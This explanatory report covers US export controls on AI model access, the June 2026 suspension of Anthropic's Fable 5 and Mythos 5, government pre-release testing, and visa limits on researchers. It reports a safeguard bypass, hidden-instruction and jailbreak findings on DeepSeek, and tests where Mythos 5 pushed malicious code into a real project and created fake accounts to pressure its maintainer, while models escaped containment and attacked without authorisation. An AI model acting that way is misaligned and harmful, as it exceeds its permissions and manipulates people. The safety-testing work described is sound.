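Suppose an American laboratory wants to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. Three employees offer to run the test: a Chinese citizen and a British citizen, both on work visas, and a green-card holder. Each would ask the model the same questions and read the answers. Suppose also that the model gives correct, unpublished instructions for producing a pathogen on the control list.

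The green-card holder needs no licence, whatever passport they hold. For the other two, it depends on whether their country belongs to the Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate their controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. BIS's *Part 742* requires a licence to send technology for producing most listed pathogens to any country outside the group. Britain is a member and China is not, so the British citizen can run the test without a licence but the Chinese citizen needs one. If the model's output included instructions for making ricin, both would need a licence. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists ricin as one of two toxins under BIS's strictest controls, which apply even to Britain.

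BIS would judge the Chinese employee's application case by case. It denies applications when the release would make a "material contribution" to a chemical or biological weapon, and it considers the stated purpose, the risk of diversion and the reliability of the people involved. A safety test inside an American company should do fairly well on those criteria, though applications concerning China also face a separate national security review.

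The timing is a bigger problem. The laboratory must apply for a licence before the test, but the test is how it finds out what the model will output. If the model refuses or gets the science wrong, it releases nothing controlled and the Chinese employee never needed a licence. If it answers well, the release happens as soon as the employee reads the answer. A cautious manager will therefore give the job to one of the other two.

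All of this applies whether or not BIS controls the model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the rules cover information because of its content, so a missile schematic is just as restricted when a chatbot produces it as when an engineer draws it. The Law Reform Institute tested this by asking models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without trying to bypass their safeguards. Every model produced information that probably counted as controlled technical data for at least one type of military equipment. The testers didn't build anything to check the answers and didn't disclose the types of equipment, so this is weak evidence of how much a hostile government could gain.

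Much of what a model writes repeats public material, which is exempt. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and giving them to one user doesn't publish them. A Just Security article concludes that the company running the model is probably the exporter, even when a user has tricked the model, because civil liability doesn't depend on intent. Neither BIS nor the State Department had given authoritative guidance on this when the article appeared. Internal models carry more risk than public ones because they are often more capable and may not yet have safeguards.

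The missile example falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs for weapons and related technical data. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, BIS looks at a person's latest citizenship or permanent residence, while ITAR counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence. BIS would therefore treat a researcher born in Shanghai who became British 20 years ago as British, but the State Department would also treat them as Chinese, and its policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A laboratory can't always tell beforehand which system an answer will fall under.

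| Employee | Most listed pathogens (BIS) | Ricin (BIS) | Weapons data (State Department) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-card holder | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| British citizen | No licence | Licence needed | Approval usually needed |
| British citizen, formerly Chinese | No licence | Licence needed | Refusal likely |
| Chinese citizen | Licence needed, decided case by case | Licence needed, decided case by case | Refusal by policy |

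### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend their software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

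Accounts of what came next differ. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after hearing from Amazon.

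The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. It was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without issuing a general rule. Just Security explained at the time that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one was far broader. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as requiring a licence for access by any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

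Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone, including the Americans the order still allowed to use them. Its other models stayed available. Some holders of Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April, reportedly kept their access too.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the episode a misunderstanding. It said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases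 of leading models. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic later reported that much weaker models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code from the Amazon report. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the claim is specific and rivals could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position. The government's broader worry was still reasonable, because Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and a better bypass of Fable's safeguards might have exposed the same skills.

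A worldwide ban is harder to justify. Fear of Chinese and Russian intelligence doesn't by itself explain why a Canadian employee in San Francisco needed a licence. One possible reason is that technology can leak through friendly countries. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That would justify vetting partners, but it is a much weaker reason for cutting off the company's own engineers.

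The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter: a 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies, and a BIS rule on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power. The military intelligence rule refers to particular countries, so BIS had to stretch it to cover the whole world. BIS had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code or technology, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the bureau doesn't already have it.

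Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The Commerce Department has withdrawn the order, so the court may never rule on whether it was lawful.

### Trusted partners, then everyone

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to institutions named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor reported that the annex named more than 100 institutions, all American. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. As written, it allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, again, but they still needed a licence for Fable 5.

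OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. Such lists make sense for urgent cyber defence but suit safety research less well. Anthropic described its approved partners as organisations that run and protect critical infrastructure. An independent group that tests models for deception doesn't fit that description, and it can't plan a six-month study around access that a minister may withdraw at any time. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody has agreed what "adequate" access for outside evaluators means, which makes it easy to leave them off the lists.

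The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

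### What happened to the safety testers

The order made no exception for safety work. Just Security reports that Anthropic cut off its own foreign employees, so any of them who were testing Fable's safeguards had to stop using the model. The timing was bad because Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch, and it now had a reported weakness to fix. Anthropic did not say in either of its public statements how many foreign safety staff it had, or whether they moved to other models or did nothing for two weeks, so the harm to research is unknown.

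American testing continued during the shutdown. Anthropic built and tested its new classifier, Amazon helped review the evidence, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Britain's AI Security Institute was worse off. It had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but because its staff are foreign persons, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let them use either model after 12 June. The second letter's list of American institutions didn't help them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) includes foreign AI safety institutes among those affected by such restrictions, but doesn't describe any test that stopped. The institute may have had nothing under way that fortnight, and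 it has since tested later Anthropic models. Anthropic also offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the order took it away days later.

The ban kept testers away from an existing model. Chatham House's analysis gives a good reason to doubt that it also slowed AI development, because restricting a finished model does not stop a company from training the next one. Fortune (2026) carried speculation that safety-minded employees at Anthropic might have welcomed the ban as a way to slow development.

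### How many people the rule could reach

Just Security's article on vetting collects the main figures. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. MacroPolo, which tracks AI talent, found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had done their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also estimated that 72% of China-educated AI researchers were working at US institutions. The 72% figure looks high given the estimate that China overtook the US in NeurIPS papers in 2025.

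An employer can't use these figures to work out how many licences it would need. Many foreign-born researchers have since become citizens or got green cards, and an American who studied in Beijing isn't a foreign person. The data also cover AI in general, since companies don't publish the nationalities of their staff. The data do show that a laboratory that refused to hire foreign persons would lose access to a large part of the field.

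People the law doesn't cover could also react to the order. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted in June that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China. He made that guess within a day of the order, and no published count has yet confirmed it. The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on 2 June.

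### Technology control plans

Just Security proposes a remedy that defence and chip companies already use, the technology control plan, which sets out written procedures for deciding which employees may see controlled technology. In a plan, BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks. An AI company would have to adapt the information security part. Other industries log which files an employee opened, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file, so the company would log employees' questions and the model's answers instead.

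Under the proposal, the depth of vetting would depend on how much harm a person's access could do. Most employees would face only a check of their immigration status and of government blacklists. Those who use unreleased models or run biological, chemical or cyber tests would also answer questions about their contacts abroad. The few who can copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would need something close to a government security clearance, with continuous checks.

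This is much better than a ban on foreigners, and most staff would hardly notice it, but it places the heaviest demands on the people who do safety testing. One model for the second level of vetting is an ITAR rule on "substantive contacts", which include regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals. A researcher who attends safety workshops in Beijing and writes papers with colleagues there would have both kinds of contact. Unless the vetting distinguishes open scientific work from other ties, international collaboration on AI safety could count against someone who wants to do safety tests.

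Some cases would still require a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides. Just Security gives no estimate of the time or cost. A large company can presumably move someone to another project for a few months. A small evaluation group whose only virologist is waiting for a licence may miss the period before release when the test would have been useful.

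A plan can't solve the problem for Chinese nationals under the arms rules, because the State Department refuses them licences by policy. According to Just Security, laboratories would probably have to exclude them from tests designed to draw out weapons information, including some chemical, biological and nuclear evaluations. Those excluded could still use the model for other work. If Chinese-educated researchers are as numerous as MacroPolo's figures suggest, the exclusion could noticeably reduce the pool of testers.

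American employment law also makes vetting harder. Most leading AI companies are based in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the inquiry, get written consent and offer the person a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which campaigns against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies shouldn't show counterintelligence findings to the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government do the sensitive part of the vetting and give the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of 5 June lists help with vetting among the services that agencies may offer AI companies. But a researcher who fails a secret check has little chance of correcting a mistake in it.

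A plan also would not have kept Anthropic's foreign staff at work on 12 June, because the letter required a licence for every foreign person, however well the company had vetted them. A good plan might have sped up those licences, and might have persuaded officials to exempt employees from the start instead of two weeks later.

### No general rule yet

The department withdrew the order without settling whether using a model can count as an export. No general rule on access to AI models appears to have followed, and Just Security was still calling for one after the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had ended. BIS has ways to write such a rule; Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary control-list category that BIS keeps for new technologies, with published technical thresholds so that every developer would know which models worry the government. Exemptions for safety evaluators are difficult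 to arrange in the 90 minutes after a letter arrives, but a rule like that could include them by name.

Meanwhile, Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to prepare for another order. If it can screen users next time, only foreigners will lose access. That would disrupt the company less, but it would also remove some of the pressure to end the restriction quickly, since American customers would no longer be affected as much as everyone else, as they were in the June shutdown.

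## Shared evaluations: who may test whose models

The Commerce Department needed a formal letter to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026. Keeping an unreleased model from a foreign testing body requires no such letter. British law doesn't oblige developers to share their models, so a company can decline to send one, either by its own choice or at a government's request. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lost access to American models this way in September and got it back in October.

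### What a foreign tester needs

A foreign testing body needs early access to the model with some safeguards off, help from people who know the model, and permission to publish. Early access matters because the developer can still change the safeguards before launch. A tester who gets the model after launch can still find flaws, but people are already using it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes how such access worked in 2025. By Anthropic's account, government researchers received its systems at several stages of development, in configurations the public never saw, along with internal security information. Anthropic then changed its defences in response to their findings.

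A tester who gets only the public version of a model mostly learns how well its safeguards block questions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of an OpenAI model before its public release. AISI turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking to see what the model would attempt without them. In simulated exercises, the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI might have missed this if OpenAI had given it access only to the public version.

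Testers can depend heavily on a developer's staff. When METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, it had 10 business days of access and could see the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). It also received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and it relied mainly on this information rather than on its own tests. A company could therefore weaken an evaluation by answering questions slowly. Testing bodies also need their own specialists, and AISI pays less than the private sector.

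METR wrote the first draft of its summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. Such a review can prevent the publication of trade secrets and dangerous details. It also gives a tester who hopes to be invited back a reason to soften its criticism.

Governments can influence access to models informally. In June President Trump ordered a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the US government 30 days before a wider release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the order ruled out turning this into a licensing regime. Later that month, before the process existed, the administration asked OpenAI to limit a release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

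By August, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly needed government approval for their lists of partners who could use their most powerful models. The White House called participation voluntary, but sources quoted in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* disagreed. The June export order had just forced Anthropic to switch off two models, so companies had good reason not to treat a request as optional.

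### How Britain lost its access

The leading American developers had let AISI test their models before release since its early days. In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI could also test the model's successor, Mythos 5, although Anthropic had otherwise limited it to selected American organisations.

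AISI had turned on internet access and disabled the cyber safeguards for its work on Mythos 5 in July. Its testers later found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm. AISI has since improved its containment and monitoring. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations, according to Ticong.

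On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 together with Fable 5.1, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report published the same day, credits METR with external testing. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

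Anthropic did not explain why it skipped the UK's pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1. The July incident was one plausible reason, but OpenAI still trusted the British testers at AISI enough to give them GPT-6 Astra with the classifiers off at about the same time. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

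Politico offered a better explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and defended the policy "because they're American companies". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, notes that both companies declined to comment and the White House did not reply. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, did acknowledge that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

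Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had withheld from AISI within a month. The count is based on Politico's sources, and neither company had confirmed it when Kelly's article appeared.

### The reversal, and the November models

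The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment to Reuters. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, so the reversal may be part of a broader change in attitude towards AI safety.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that AISI would keep its early access and that he was "very confident" it could test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

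Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, because on 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal, Mythos 5.1 launched without AISI having tested it. AISI can still test the model, but too late to influence the launch.

OpenAI did share its next major model, GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested it between 10 and 13 November, before its launch, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the model's cyber safeguards were off. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. AISI had spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber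 Security Centre had reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. A developer's warning about its own product is more useful to other governments when an outside body has checked it.

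There is less evidence about Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the model's system card has a section on AISI's testing, so Anthropic was working with AISI again, but the heading doesn't show when the testers got the model or on what terms. METR's access is better documented. METR (2026) dates its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before release and one day before Politico's story. An American nonprofit could therefore study an unreleased Anthropic model in the same week that an allied government's testers were reportedly waiting for access.

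| Date in 2026 | Event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing | Anthropic confirmed the release; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| 24–25 September | Reports that the White House wanted US agencies to test first | Unnamed American and British officials |
| 11 October | Report that the US had dropped the request | The Telegraph; no immediate comment from the White House or the companies |
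| 12 October | Britain said it would keep pre-release access | Narayan, on the record |
| 10–13 November | AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release | AISI |

### Europe gets the older model

The EU waited longer than Britain for access and got less of it. The June export order had interrupted Anthropic's first offer of access to the EU. After months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not use, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Next Web.

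Testing an older model is still worthwhile because Mythos 5 and its successor probably share many weaknesses, and European agencies can use either to look for flaws in their own software. But ENISA could not influence a launch that had happened three months earlier. Despite the AI Office's legal powers, ENISA's testers did not get access before release.

### Should American agencies test first?

The security argument for American priority is better than the remark about American companies. If a model can break into a well-defended network for $50, US agencies have good reason to look for holes in their own systems before more people get it. Each additional testing site is also another place where an experiment can escape, as AISI's did in July. But in September Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

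The US government also has the arrangements it needs to test models first. It has updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and has newer testing agreements with other developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

An agreement to test models doesn't guarantee that the government can test them well. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the treatment of AISI a "worrying precedent" and said it had more overall capacity than CAISI. CAISI's budget is much smaller, which supports his claim about capacity. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release tests, and evaluators in the US are among the users of Inspect, its free testing software. If only CAISI sees a model before launch, the smaller team has to find any problems without AISI's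 help.

The United States can test models first without excluding Britain. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days and METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1, so the 30 days in Trump's June order would leave time for both governments to test a model. Britain misses out when a company launches before the American review is over, or when nobody passes the model on afterwards. Setting a fixed date for giving AISI the model would meet most of the American security concern with little disadvantage to AISI.

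Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, doubts that any such arrangement would last. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and he called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". His prediction looks weaker after November's tests than it did in September, but Narayan's caution suggests that the minister partly agrees with him.

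Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. Britain could make it a condition of selling a model there. Such a law might have applied to Fable 5.1, which was on general release, but it would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. A company could also respond by launching later in Britain, or not at all.

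### The international network

The ten-member network of government institutes avoids much of this trouble because its early joint tests used models that anyone could download. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. For the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in how each team set up a test could change the scores.

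The multilingual exercise that followed covered ten languages and used the open-weight models Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The testers translated harmful requests, put them to both models and had both people and another AI system judge the answers. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the automated judge was not reliable enough to replace human reviewers. An English-speaking institute working alone could easily have missed both problems.

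The organisers of the third exercise, the 2025 test of AI agents, wanted to improve testing methods rather than rank the models. An agent's score can depend on how many attempts it gets or which tools the testers supply, so two governments may disagree about how dangerous a model is only because they tested it differently. These joint exercises make later results easier to compare, but they reveal little about the unreleased American models that worry governments most.

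The members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with no change in membership. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the US had dropped "Safety" from its own. The new name probably made it easier for the US to stay, because it describes technical work that the Trump administration supports more readily than work labelled safety.

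China had no obvious institute to send when the network began, and the rivalry with Washington would have made an invitation difficult anyway. Its absence limits the work. Mandarin was one of the ten languages in the second exercise, for example, but no mainland institute helped design the questions or interpret the answers. Chinese researchers can read the published methods and download Inspect, but they can't compare unpublished results with the members or argue for a different test before the members settle on one.

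### Testing Chinese models without asking

CAISI tests Chinese models without their developers' help. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American ones. It found that agents built on one of the DeepSeek models, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get round safeguards), R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

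CAISI needed no Chinese permission to get or publish these useful findings. In one respect, it had better access than METR had to Mythos 5.1. METR sent questions to a model on Anthropic's computers, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also study its internal workings, retrain it to remove its safeguards and repeat a test years later, and no company can cut off their access or edit their report.

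CAISI can download and test DeepSeek's models, but it can't learn from the weights what DeepSeek tested before release, how it monitors users of its own service or what its next model can do. CAISI also can't get a flaw fixed before launch. In a shared evaluation, testers can ask the developer about all of these, and the developer can point out the testers' mistakes. The developer's involvement matters more when the tester has a stake in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, used the DeepSeek findings to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Chinese developers are likely to read such a report as trade promotion even where its measurements are sound.

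Testing without cooperation also works only while Chinese companies keep releasing their weights. If DeepSeek or Alibaba closed its best models, American testers would need permission, as AISI does from American companies, and they have done little to earn it. The US government's plans also treat open and closed models differently, since the pre-release review that officials discussed with companies in August covers only closed ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

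### Chinese researchers and American models

Chinese safety researchers can't examine leading American models as easily as Americans can examine Chinese ones. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in mainland China and began blocking API access from there in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. These are company rules, so they apply even where export law would allow access.

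The rules depend on location and ownership, and apply equally to safety laboratories and commercial rivals. If an American group reports that Claude behaves deceptively, a researcher at a Beijing university can read the paper but has no authorised way to repeat the experiment, or to check whether a safeguard developed for a Chinese model also works on an American one. A Chinese citizen at a British university can do both, which gives researchers another reason to leave China.

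Some researchers could buy access through an unofficial reseller or ask a foreign colleague to run the tests. But the reseller might supply a different model from the one it advertises, which would ruin an experiment, and the colleague may be breaking the company's terms. Studying open-weight models is safer and still produces useful safety research, but the results may not hold for the more capable closed systems.

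The companies have reason to be strict, because they want to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. A safety evaluation can look very similar from the outside, because it also involves sending a model thousands of questions and saving the replies. A company could give named Chinese researchers limited accounts for agreed tests, with caps on how much output they can collect. Anthropic already checks the organisations that apply for Mythos 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Similar checks for Chinese safety researchers could start with the generally available models, where the risk would be much lower.

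## Visas and travel limits: how researcher exchange is cut

A Chinese researcher who can't use Claude in Beijing could move to a country where it is available, but American visa rules and Chinese exit rules make moving harder. Suppose a computer science graduate of Beihang University wants to do a doctorate in AI safety in California, join an American testing group and still meet colleagues from home. Different officials can stop her at each stage, under rules that have changed repeatedly since 2025.

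### Admission and the visa interview

A Chinese student from Beihang University who is admitted to a graduate programme in California will probably not get a student visa. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, keeps out many Chinese citizens who want to do graduate study or research on a student or exchange visa. It applies to those who have studied or worked at, or receive money from, an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", the policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Beihang has close ties to the defence industry, so it almost certainly counts. The proclamation exempts undergraduates, green-card holders and people in fields that officials consider harmless, which are unlikely to include AI. President Biden kept it, and it has no end date.

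The State Department has not published a list of the institutions covered. An applicant from a university that is less obviously affected may not learn that it is covered until a consular officer refuses her a visa.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and technology each year. State Department figures show nearly 2,000 refusals under the proclamation in fiscal 2021. That count leaves out people who were deterred from applying, and the pandemic had closed American consulates in China for part of that year.

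Britain's clearance scheme for sensitive subjects, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, exempts citizens of the EU, the US, Japan and several other allies. The Guardian reported that the Foreign Office turned down 1,104 people in 2022, up from 128 in 2020. Part of the increase came after Britain extended the scheme in 2021 to cover researchers as well as postgraduate students.

Applicants who pass these security rules can still be refused at the interview. American consulates refused about 41% of student visa applications in fiscal 2024, across all subjects and nationalities. Applicants must convince the officer that they will go home afterwards, which is hard for someone whose field is centred on San Francisco. In May 2025 the State Department stopped booking student interviews for about three weeks while it prepared to check applicants' social media. That same week Secretary of State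 Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields", but in August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome.

### Bans by country

Since 9 June 2025, nationality alone has been enough for the United States to refuse entry to citizens of some countries. Trump's June ban suspended nearly all entry from 12 countries, including Iran, and imposed a partial ban on seven more that stopped students and short-term visitors. An expansion on 1 January 2026 brought the total to 39 countries, including Nigeria, which is under the partial ban. The bans exempt green-card holders, dual citizens who travel on another country's passport, and athletes going to major sporting events. Scientists have no exemption as a group, although officials can admit individuals in the national interest.

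The January list did not include China or any member of the international network of testing institutes, so the bans have little effect on official model testing or US-Chinese research. They do more damage to efforts to bring African and Iranian researchers into the field. An Iranian doctoral student who was already in the US when the ban began can stay, but if her visa has expired and she goes abroad for a conference, she probably can't get another one to return.

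### The work visa

If the Beihang graduate instead took her doctorate in Britain and an American evaluation group offered her a job, she would probably need an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B workers. Official guidance limited the charge mostly to people hired from outside the US, so a laboratory could hire a foreign graduate from Stanford without paying it but would have to pay for one from Oxford. Leading AI companies can afford this for someone they really want, but for a nonprofit with ten evaluators it could cost as much as another member of staff.

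In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He found that the fee was an unauthorised tax and that the government had skipped the proper rulemaking procedure, according to the National Law Review. Four days later, the University of Michigan International Center (2026) warned that the ruling was on hold and that immigration officials could charge the fee again. On 24 July an appeals court refused to extend the pause. Officials could then no longer charge the fee, according to the employment law firm Littler, although another federal court had upheld it and that case was also on appeal.

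Trump renewed the $100,000 H-1B visa fee on 18 September (White House, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, 2026), extending it through September 2027 (Legal 500, *Business Immigration Monthly*, 2026). Three days later, Anderson (*Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026) still described the fee as blocked in court. Brown Immigration Law says the appeal will probably continue into 2027 (*Stay Permitting Collection of the $100K H-1B Fee Denied by First Circuit*).

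Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rulemaking process. That would address the judge's complaint about procedure, but perhaps not his view that only Congress can impose such a tax. An employer planning to hire from abroad in 2027 can't tell whether it will owe the usual fees or an extra $100,000. Littler adds that employers often misunderstood the policy and that it deterred many from sponsoring foreign workers. Some of them probably gave up on candidates for whom they would have owed nothing.

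### Entry to a government laboratory

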